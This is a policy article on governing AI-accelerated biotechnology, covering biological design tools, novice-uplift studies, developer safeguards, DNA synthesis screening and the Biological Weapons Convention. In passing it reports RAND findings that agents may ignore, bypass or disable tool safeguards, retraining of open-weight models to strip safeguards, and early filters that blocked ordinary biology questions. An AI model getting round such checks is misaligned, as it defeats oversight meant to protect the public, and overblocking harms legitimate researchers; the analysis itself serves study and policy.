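# International controls on AI-accelerated biotechnology and the problem of non-participating states

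## What are AI biological design tools, and how much do they add to the risk?

AI-accelerated biotechnology uses artificial intelligence to predict, design and test proteins, genomes and other biological material. Most of the work is ordinary medical and industrial research, but the same methods can also be used to cause harm, which makes them "dual-use". Governments worry most about biological weapons. Governments, companies and scientists have therefore proposed international controls: treaties, export rules, conditions on who may use an AI model, and checks on companies that sell made-to-order DNA. The central treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, which bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying compliance.

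Such controls depend on states taking part. A non-participating state is one that stays outside an arrangement, refuses its text, blocks its strengthening or does not carry it out. When governments do not negotiate, experts and former officials sometimes meet unofficially instead, which is known as Track II dialogue. How much effort these controls and talks deserve depends on how much AI adds to a danger that existed before it. Biosecurity, meaning measures against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents, data or know-how, is decades older than current AI models.

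### Design tools, general-purpose models and agents

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or genomes. RFdiffusion, for example, generates new protein structures to fit a requirement the user sets. Other tools, such as Evo 1 and Evo 2, work on whole genomes. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) explains that these two models resemble the language models behind chatbots but predict genetic sequences instead of text.

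General-purpose AI models, such as chatbots, are trained on broad data but can also help with biology, for example by explaining a paper, drafting an experimental plan or suggesting why an experiment failed. They overlap with biological design tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, counts some large biological models as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks.

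An AI agent is a general-purpose model with added planning, memory and access to outside software, which can carry out a long task by itself. This roughly follows the definition in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers. Most advanced biological design tools require a user who can choose the right tool, prepare the input, run the program from a command line, read a technical output and pass the result to the next tool. An agent can do much of this work for the user.

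Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent for an enzyme that keeps working at a higher temperature. From that one request, the agent searches the literature for related enzymes, runs a prediction tool to obtain their structures, and passes those structures to a design tool, which proposes variants. It then scores the variants with another program and returns a shortlist. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already use biological design tools when given plain directions. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND tests from June 2026 in which agents managed the first steps of selecting and operating such tools. It expects agents to carry out longer sequences of steps, with experimental planning and repeated rounds of improvement, in the near future.

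The Forum separates two ways AI could raise the risk. It may lower the barrier to entry, letting people with little training do what used to take years to learn. Or it may raise the ceiling of harm, letting experts make something worse than they could before. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over which of the two risks matters more. The answer affects what a control should aim at, because a filter on a public chatbot may stop a novice but do little about a state laboratory.

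### From a design on a screen to physical material

A digital design for a protein or a virus can't harm anyone until somebody builds it. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes the field as a stack of three layers: the AI, the biological data it uses, and the manufacturing that turns digital instructions into a product. Dividing these layers further shows where a government or company could intervene.

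| Stage | What happens | Where a control could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Databases supply the sequences and measurements from which a model learns | Leaving out or restricting data on dangerous pathogens |
| Model | A developer trains the model and releases it | Testing before release; refusals and filters; managed access |
| Design | A user or an agent produces candidates and ranks them | Logs, monitoring of tool use, human review of high-risk work |
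| DNA supplier | A company makes the ordered DNA or RNA and ships it | Synthesis screening |
| Laboratory | Staff or robots build the design, test it and correct it | Biosafety rules, licences for sensitive equipment |

Managed access means giving a model or dataset only to vetted users, under set conditions. Synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the supplier ships the material. Open-weight models are an obvious gap in controls at the model stage, because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone can then run and alter and no one can recall.

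Another reason safeguards inside a single design tool look weak is that an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND experiments from July 2026 that suggest this, and concludes that protection has to cover the model, the agent software, the tool and the wider infrastructure together. In August 2026, RAND set out nine mitigation strategies and called the danger potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

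The last two stages are still hard. AI designs often fail when built, so a laboratory has to make and test many to find a few that work. The Belfer Center considers the need for trained staff, specialised equipment, suppliers and experimental validation a real but weakening barrier to misuse.

### What the tools have done in expert hands

The most striking result so far is the first set of complete genomes designed by generative AI for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, published them in *Science* on 6 August 2026. The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to generate thousands of candidates modelled on phiX174, a small and well-studied phage. They chose 302 for laboratory work, according to Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor* (2026). Xinhua's *AI used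 to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they built 285 of these, of which 16 (nearly 6%) produced working phages that multiplied and killed bacteria. Some of the 16 beat phiX174 in direct competition, and a mixture of them killed bacterial strains that had become resistant to it.

None of the 16 infects people, animals or plants. The team worked with a harmless strain of bacteria, and the models' training data excluded viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. The experiment is therefore evidence that AI can design a whole working genome, but only weak evidence about whether it could do so for dangerous viruses, because nobody ran the test on them.

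The phage work supersedes part of what the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in 2025. They found that no available AI tool could design a working virus from scratch, and *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026) sets out their reasoning. Whether a phage modelled on a known relative counts as "from scratch" is open to argument. The Academies also concluded that AI could not design an agent with pandemic potential, because virulence and spread depend on many interactions between virus and host for which good data do not exist. The phage work does not overturn that conclusion. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites a finding by Black and colleagues that the viable genomes from Evo 2 are evolutionarily close to known sequences, but argues that this limited novelty does not remove the safety concern.

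OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a US company that runs automated laboratories, tested whether a general-purpose model could improve a laboratory process carried out by robots. The model proposed recipes for producing a protein, the robots ran them, and the measurements informed the next batch. After about 36,000 reactions, the companies reported that the cost of the protein had fallen by about 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. The task was benign and narrow, since it involved improving a known process against a single number that a machine could measure, and the companies were reporting on their own product. The experiment still bears on the risk because it did not require manual skill at the bench, and the trials with novices show how much that skill matters.

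### What AI adds for beginners

General-purpose models score well on written tests of biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Such scores do not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. Two studies from February 2026 tested this, and their results appear to conflict.

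In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Participants received safety training and a short course on using chatbots, but no guidance after that. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

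Only four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference. The chatbot group did better at the cell-culture task, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group, but that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The trial makes a large effect from chatbots look unlikely, but a moderate one is still plausible. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis that they chose afterwards, and estimated that a chatbot makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The interval around the estimate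 runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a modest handicap, no effect, or an improvement of more than two and a half times. Participants with chatbots also got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested participants only on computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific or technical training and some programming experience, worked on longer coding problems either with or without AI. The tasks came from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant questions, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

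Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift here. They describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times "more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold, and most answers were still wrong. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score to compare. On a virology test, they scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices.

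Zhang and colleagues write in their summary of this study that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, and this figure has been widely repeated. In their detailed results, they write only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. Participants who didn't mention an obstacle may not have met one, or may not have thought it worth writing down. Either way, the safeguards of mid-2025 were not much of an obstacle.

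#### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is that one study asked for written answers, while the other required people to produce a dish of living cells. Both groups in the laboratory study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had no way to recognize these errors.

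The users also limited how much the models helped, both at the computer and in the laboratory. At the computer, models working alone often outscored novices who had the same models to help them. In the laboratory, people who used the chatbots more did no better at the cell-culture task, the only one with enough successes to check for such a link. Training users better, or giving them an agent that needs less steering, might therefore raise uplift even without a more capable model.

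Both studies relied mostly on models from the first half of 2025, so the age of the models does not explain their disagreement. Developers have released several generations since then, which limits what either study can show about current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier. But their trial was also easier than a real attempt, because it supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, broke the process into separate tasks, and so left out many of the problems an attacker would have to solve.

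Evidence from before 2026 is thinner. Bengio and colleagues describe small early uplift studies that found little or no effect. They also describe a later study, from Anthropic's own testing, in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Researchers cannot simply run the decisive experiment, because it could breach national security law or the BWC.

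### What developers say about their own models

Companies have to decide what to release without waiting for that evidence, and in 2025 three of them began to treat biological risk as a reason for extra safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability", its label for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to set off the company's early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both presented their decisions as precautions, as they had no definite evidence that a model had reached the relevant capability threshold but could not rule it out.

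By August 2026 Anthropic was describing a newer model differently. "Fable 5 can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks", the company stated in a disclosure that the Hindustan Times quoted that November, adding that the model could give operational support on others. Anthropic said this can help a researcher with a new treatment but might also help someone developing a biological weapon. It had launched the model with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions. The August update cut those false alarms by about 85%, and in September the company began giving vetted life scientists more access. It also said that it had repeatedly shut down attempts at misuse, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons.

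In 2026 OpenAI publicly emphasised defence. In April it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and in May it launched a programme that supports vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools. In June it argued that societies must build resilience faster than AI raises the risk. It also offers $50,000 to vetted testers who can break its biological safeguards. Google DeepMind announced a comparable programme of prevention, detection and response with its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

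These companies are describing their own products, and each has an interest in seeming both powerful and careful. Outside checks are partial. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, examined OpenAI models that came after GPT-5.4 and concluded that their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. Neither of the February studies addressed experts. SecureBio did not systematically test how well the safeguards hold up against a determined user.

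### How many design tools are dangerous, and how many have safeguards

Company ratings cover general-purpose models, but design tools often come from universities and small laboratories. Bengio and colleagues report the best-known figures for these tools: 23% of the highest-performing tools have high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. A separate study with a different sample found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any form of safeguard.

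The first two come from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025 by Webster and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. They assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the top category, "Red", according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The 23% is those 13 tools, and the 61.5% is only eight of the 13.

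The raters scored each tool on its capabilities relevant to misuse, its technical maturity and its availability. Because availability counts towards the score, an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than a closed one with the same capabilities, so the high share of open tools in the Red group partly reflects the scoring method. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed in the final round. Withholding the names is a sensible precaution, but it prevents other experts from checking the ratings tool by tool.

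The 3% also needs care because many biological tools classify images or check data quality, and safeguards on them would protect no one. A low share is alarming only among tools that could do harm, and the figure does not separate those out. The field has also grown beyond the sample. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, introduced an earlier dataset from the research institute Epoch AI with a little over 360 models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196, though some of that growth comes from counting new categories.

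Despite these reservations, the surveys support the conclusion that the companies with the strictest filters cover only part of the route from data to design. Bengio and colleagues judge that technical protections for design tools lag behind those for general-purpose models.

### Why governments want the tools

The benefits are large enough to explain most of the reluctance to impose restrictions. In the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, RAND Europe researcher Zakaria (2026) covers them alongside the risks, noting that design tools could speed up work on drugs and vaccines by supplying insights that once took years of experiments. Faster research would help the drug industry, where the number of new medicines approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2012, according to the Belfer Center.

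Phages are the clearest case of a result that brings both a benefit and a risk. Doctors are running short of antibiotics that work. In Switzerland alone, about 300 people a year die of infections with resistant bacteria, according to a federal health office estimate reported in Watson. A method that designs new phages faster than bacteria can adapt would be very valuable. But in a commentary that *Science* published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University saw the same method as a reason to legally require screening of synthetic DNA orders.

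In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first task is to speed up research on disease, medicines and vaccines, and its second is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In the United States, the Belfer Center wants binding safeguards for AI models and DNA suppliers. In the same report, it insists that the country must keep its lead over China in AI and biotechnology, and warns that excessive regulation would slow American medicine.

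## Why can no country control these tools alone?

A government can bind only the people and companies within its reach, but biological AI tools already come from many countries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 such tools from 76 countries, and almost as many appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. A single project may use a model from one country, a database in another and a DNA supplier in a third. An activity that one of those countries forbids therefore carries on elsewhere, and its results can come back across the border.

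### How a national rule leaks

Suppose a university publishes the trained parameters of a protein-design model, which its country's law allows. People abroad download the file and pass it on. Some retrain it on data the university had left out and publish the altered version from a third country. If the university's government later bans the model, it can order the university to take down the original, but it has no power over the copies abroad. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that monitoring users, withdrawing access and screening outputs all depend on a developer who still runs the model, so an open release ends all three.

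General-purpose models already spread this way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that models often pass through many hands in several jurisdictions. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, so the concern is the few who are highly motivated. Strict rules for closed models don't delay those few for long, because advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

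There is also little sign that developers of biological design tools withhold the riskier ones. Of the 57 leading tools in the Global Risk Index, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The index found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

If a DNA supplier in a country with screening rules refuses a suspicious order, the customer can get the same material from a supplier in a country without such rules. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that US rules would not bind the roughly one-third of the world's suppliers that are in China, and warns that a single lax supplier can defeat the safeguard for everyone. Smaller economies have gaps too. At least seven African countries have active markets for synthetic DNA, and none of them requires screening, according to the Global Health Security (GHS) Index's *Tracking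 Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), which scores 54 African countries on their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks.

No country can fully control data and laboratories alone, because people can use them remotely from abroad. A cloud laboratory runs experiments on its own robots for customers who send instructions over the internet. A researcher could train a model on a foreign database, run it on rented computers in another country and pay a cloud laboratory in yet another to test the designs. If the researcher's own government requires licences for sales of sensitive equipment, that rule does not apply, because the researcher buys no equipment. The government of the country where the laboratory is located may see only a foreign customer paying for a service.

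*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists inconsistent customer checks by cloud providers and weak controls on automated laboratories among the current gaps. AlBlooshi, Al Khzaimi and Ahmad, in *Generative biology*, add that the world has no coordinated system of managed access. These are expert judgements, not counts of misuse. Remote services are easier to control than published models because a laboratory or database has a physical location and an operator who can close a customer's account. But the government there has to require customer checks, and a researcher can look for a service in a country that doesn't.

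An outbreak can cross borders whatever the rules were where it began. If a dangerous pathogen escapes or someone releases it, the first cases may appear in a place with few laboratories, and infected people can travel before doctors recognise the disease. A neighbouring country's own rules on AI models and DNA orders don't protect it from that spread. Early detection is weakest in some of the places that need it most. Central Africa, where Ebola and mpox outbreaks occur and often cross borders, scores 26.7 out of 100 for detection and reporting in the GHS Index, compared with 52.7 for Southern Africa. In 2021, countries averaged 29.6 out of 100 on the 21 measures of readiness for catastrophic biological events in the GHS Index's *Bigger than COVID-19*.

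These leaks also weaken the motive to regulate. A government that restricts its own laboratories and companies loses research and business, but much of the added safety goes to other countries, and a decision in any one of them can undo it.

### The fear of handing the lead to a rival

Regulatory competition also discourages countries from imposing controls alone. The argument is that safety rules slow the companies that obey them, which lets a rival without such rules take and keep the lead in biotechnology and AI, along with the medicines, industries and military advantages they bring. The dangerous tools would still exist, but in the rival's hands, so the careful country would have given up the benefits without removing the risk. This argument is more persuasive because models spread easily, so a government can reasonably ask why it should forbid its own companies to build something that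 a foreign laboratory will soon publish.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump has since made clear he does not want to share the American lead with China. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives the United States a lead to protect and China little reason to accept limits that might keep it behind.

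In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that the argument fails even for a government that cares only about its own security. He says it assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that the speed gained is worth more than the safety lost.

Abiri disputes the idea that a lead in AI can last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He responds to concerns about the cost of rules by arguing that clear ones reduce uncertainty for investors and can push companies to innovate, as environmental standards did for car makers. He also argues that the dangers spread beyond the country that creates them. If every government drops model testing, DNA screening and legal liability to keep up, each faces more groups capable of an attack and has fewer means of stopping them.

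Abiri's evidence is stronger for some points than for others. The evidence of a shrinking gap comes from a 2025 report and concerns AI systems in general, so it doesn't show how long a lead would last in biological design, where private data and laboratories matter more. Much of the research on regulation and innovation deals with pollution, as he acknowledges, and a few months' delay matters less to a car maker than to an AI company. He also expects advanced models to guide groups with modest resources through making a biological weapon, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of that among beginners with mid-2025 models.

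Whether a country can keep sensible rules on its own depends on how long a technological lead lasts. If leads vanish within months, a government gains little from deregulating even when its rivals do, so it can keep its rules without waiting for anyone. If leads last for years, two rival governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by dropping its rules whatever the other does, yet both end up less safe than if both had kept them. Telling them about the shared danger won't change their behaviour, so they need an agreement and a way to check whether the other side is keeping it.

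### Which controls really cost competitiveness

The competitive argument against regulation groups together controls that differ greatly in how much they harm competitiveness. The Belfer Center looks for controls that reduce catastrophic risk without slowing legitimate medical research. A control harms competitiveness if it delays a product, makes it less useful or shuts researchers out of a tool that their rivals can still use.

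Delaying a release is probably the safeguard that sets a developer back most, because open models are so close behind that a safety review of a few months can use up the whole lead. Keeping a model's parameters private also sets the developer back, because it loses the outside users who would have adopted and improved the model. This would hurt China more, since AI development there relies more on open models. Broad filters, such as Anthropic's first ones for Fable 5, also make a model less useful to scientists.

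Screening DNA orders costs AI developers very little. ChinaTalk observes that the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, and concludes that neither Washington nor Beijing has a strong reason to oppose screening. Suppliers do have reason to worry about screening alone, because they would compete with companies that don't pay for it. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. Telling another government about a serious AI incident doesn't slow research, though it may reveal secrets. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a US-China incident channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information.

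It is harder to tell whether managed access sacrifices innovation for security. India Hook-Barnard, who heads the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, told AlBlooshi and colleagues that "Security and innovation are not a trade-off", because people collaborate more readily under a system they trust. She offers no measurements to support this. A scientist at a large university may lose only a few days to vetting, but a student or a small company abroad may never get through it.

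Governments more readily adopt controls that protect a technological lead. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China did not sign, and VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrases its foreign ministry as objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings". Stopping theft may also keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but the signatories could agree to this without slowing their own companies.

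### How uneven national oversight is

The most cited figure in this debate is that 94% of countries lack systems to govern dual-use research. AlBlooshi and colleagues repeat it without a date. It comes from the 2021 GHS Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published that December. The index covers 195 countries, according to NTI's *2021 Global Health Security Index Finds All Countries Remain Dangerously Unprepared* (2021), so 94% is about 183 countries.

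The GHS Index's 94% figure is narrower than the usual wording suggests. It covers countries that lacked measures such as national laws or regulations, a responsible agency, or formal assessments of dual-use research, but it does not cover rules on AI models. The researchers used public documents, so they would have missed an unpublished policy, and a country gets credit for having a law even if nobody enforces it. The figure also gives a country with almost no advanced biology the same weight as the United States.

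National oversight of dual-use research is weak. In the GHS Index's *Global preparedness* (2021), countries averaged 2.6 out of 100 for dual-use research, by far the lowest average for any topic. They averaged 18.7 for biosecurity and 20.9 for biosafety. Even among the 27 countries with laboratories at the highest containment level, only one had comprehensive legislation on dual-use research, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023).

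The 2026 update, which covers only Africa, found that six countries (Djibouti, Malawi, Mali, Rwanda, Seychelles and Uganda) now have an agency responsible for dual-use research, up from none in 2021. None of the 54 countries has passed a law requiring oversight of such research, and the average score is 1.85 out of 100. But governments can improve quickly when they decide to. South Africa's score for biosecurity in general rose from 6 to 54 in five years.

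GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison of larger economies. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, searched the public documents of ten members of the G20 group of major economies for language similar to ten components of American laboratory guidance, such as risk assessment, staff training and inventories.

| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable |
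|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 |

China's documents are closer to the American guidance than the United Kingdom's are. China, Australia and Canada were the only members whose documents matched most of the extra American precautions for high-risk agents and research, but China's did not require security checks on the people who handle those agents. The GAO did not examine whether any member enforces its rules. The GAO's method can also mislead. For example, Japan scores zero because its general guidance covers only genetically modified organisms, although Japanese officials said that research institutes take it into account for other work.

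The US rules used as the standard for comparison also have gaps. The main US laboratory manual is advisory, and the dual-use policies in the comparison apply to federally funded research. In July 2026 the government went further and barred federal funding for defined types of dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. That ban does not settle which experiments private or foreign sponsors may fund.

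Oversight of AI models is also uneven. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing body has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one.

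China has more binding rules but divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. Its rules on generative AI depend on whether a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The rules might therefore not cover a model that a Chinese developer releases only to users abroad. This gap could matter for biology. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

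### Four ways of not taking part

Some governments lack the money or staff to write and enforce rules. Others object to a particular agreement, or want its protection without its limits. In practice, non-participation takes four forms:

- Never joining: three of Africa's 54 countries have not signed the BWC, according to the GHS Index.
- Joining the talks but refusing the text: the United States sent its vice president to the 2025 Paris AI summit, then declined to sign the summit's statement.
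- Staying inside while blocking stronger rules: the United States belongs to the BWC, but in 2001 it rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance.
- Signing without carrying out: at least 15 of the 49 African countries that have ratified the BWC do not appear among those the GHS Index counts as submitting the information reports that members agreed to exchange.

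## What do existing treaties and export controls cover?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already bans biological weapons designed with AI. NTI's *The Next 50 Years* (2025) describes it as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban production of an entire category of weapons. The encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties and eight states outside the treaty. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel never signed, while Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria signed but did not ratify. The United States, China and Russia are all parties, so their obligations are clear, but it is difficult to find out whether they meet them.

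### What the BWC's articles require

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Analysts call this test, which the article uses instead of a list of pathogens, the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from analyst Richard Guthrie's daily accounts of BWC meetings since 2006, explains it as a ban on everything relevant to the treaty unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. For example, a government laboratory may keep a small stock of a dangerous virus to test vaccines, but a stock far larger than the tests need would break the treaty.

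The article covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", including those that come from nature, a laboratory or an AI model. Guthrie adds that the ban extends to pathogens and toxins that haven't been discovered yet. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) also concludes that the definition can cover future technology without being rewritten.

It is harder to say whether Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers the AI model itself. On a plain reading, a program that predicts protein structures is neither an agent nor a weapon, and most of its uses are peaceful. But Article I also bans development, and a government that uses the program to design a weapon has arguably begun to develop one before any laboratory builds it. Whether the ban applies depends on the government's purpose, which a design file seldom reveals.

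Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to transfer banned items to anyone, or to help any state, group of states or international organisation make or acquire them. A government would break this rule if it knowingly supplied a design tool to a weapons programme. The rule is much harder to apply to a university that publishes a model for anyone to use, with no intention of helping such a programme.

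Article IV of the BWC requires each member to prohibit and prevent banned activity on its territory and anywhere under its control. The treaty therefore reaches companies and scientists through national laws, and each government decides which laws it needs. This helps explain the very uneven national oversight that the GHS Index recorded. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond. The BWC itself does not require companies to report what they find, so any such duty would depend on national law.

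A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, with whatever evidence it has. The Council may then investigate, but any of its five permanent members can veto that. Russia made the first Article VI complaint in October 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Both countries denied it, and UN disarmament officials said they knew of no such programme. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The procedure did little to settle the facts, and it would probably work no better for future complaints against a permanent member, which could veto an inquiry into itself.

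Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries see this as what they receive in return for giving up biological weapons. It often conflicts with Article III, which bans helping anyone acquire such weapons, because the same fermenter or software can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons programme, and the exporting government cannot be sure how the buyer will use it.

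### What the BWC lacks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors and no organisation to carry out inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has both, and its members must declare relevant plants and open them to inspection. BWC members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but they have no legal duty to submit them. A support unit of a few people collects the reports but has no power to check them.

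The BWC also has no permanent scientific body. Its members review new science mainly at conferences held about every five years, which is slow for a field where a new generation of models appears within months. On 17 August 2026, eleven days after *Science* published the AI-designed phage genomes, the Brazilian ambassador chairing talks in Geneva told delegates about recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. He had no treaty body to ask for an assessment. Experts outside government have proposed several designs for such a body.

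Biological weapons have not become widespread over the past half-century, though many commentators feared they would. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie says he thinks the BWC has played a major part in that. The treaty's influence is difficult to separate from the weapons' own drawbacks, since they are slow and unpredictable, but the ban has at least made it harder for a government to admit to having them.

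### How the verification talks collapsed in 2001

In the 1990s, BWC members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to add the verification system the convention lacks. Under the draft, governments would have had to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to some of them. A new organisation would have run the system and investigated suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheater and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection had some merit, because equipment used to make a vaccine can also make a weapon, so an inspector may find nothing conclusive. Supporters replied that declarations and visits would still make cheating riskier and more expensive.

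The talks ran by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop them. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that some delegates wanted to continue anyway. A protocol without the United States would have left out the largest biotechnology industry, but it could have given the participating states some practice inspecting one another. Instead, verification was largely off the agenda for two decades.

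### The working group that took up verification again

At their Ninth Review Conference in 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not agree on a review of how each article was working because of allegations that some states were doing weapons-related research, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. They did agree to set up a working group to strengthen the treaty "in all its aspects", according to the decision quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group's seven topics include verification, scientific developments, national laws and peaceful cooperation.

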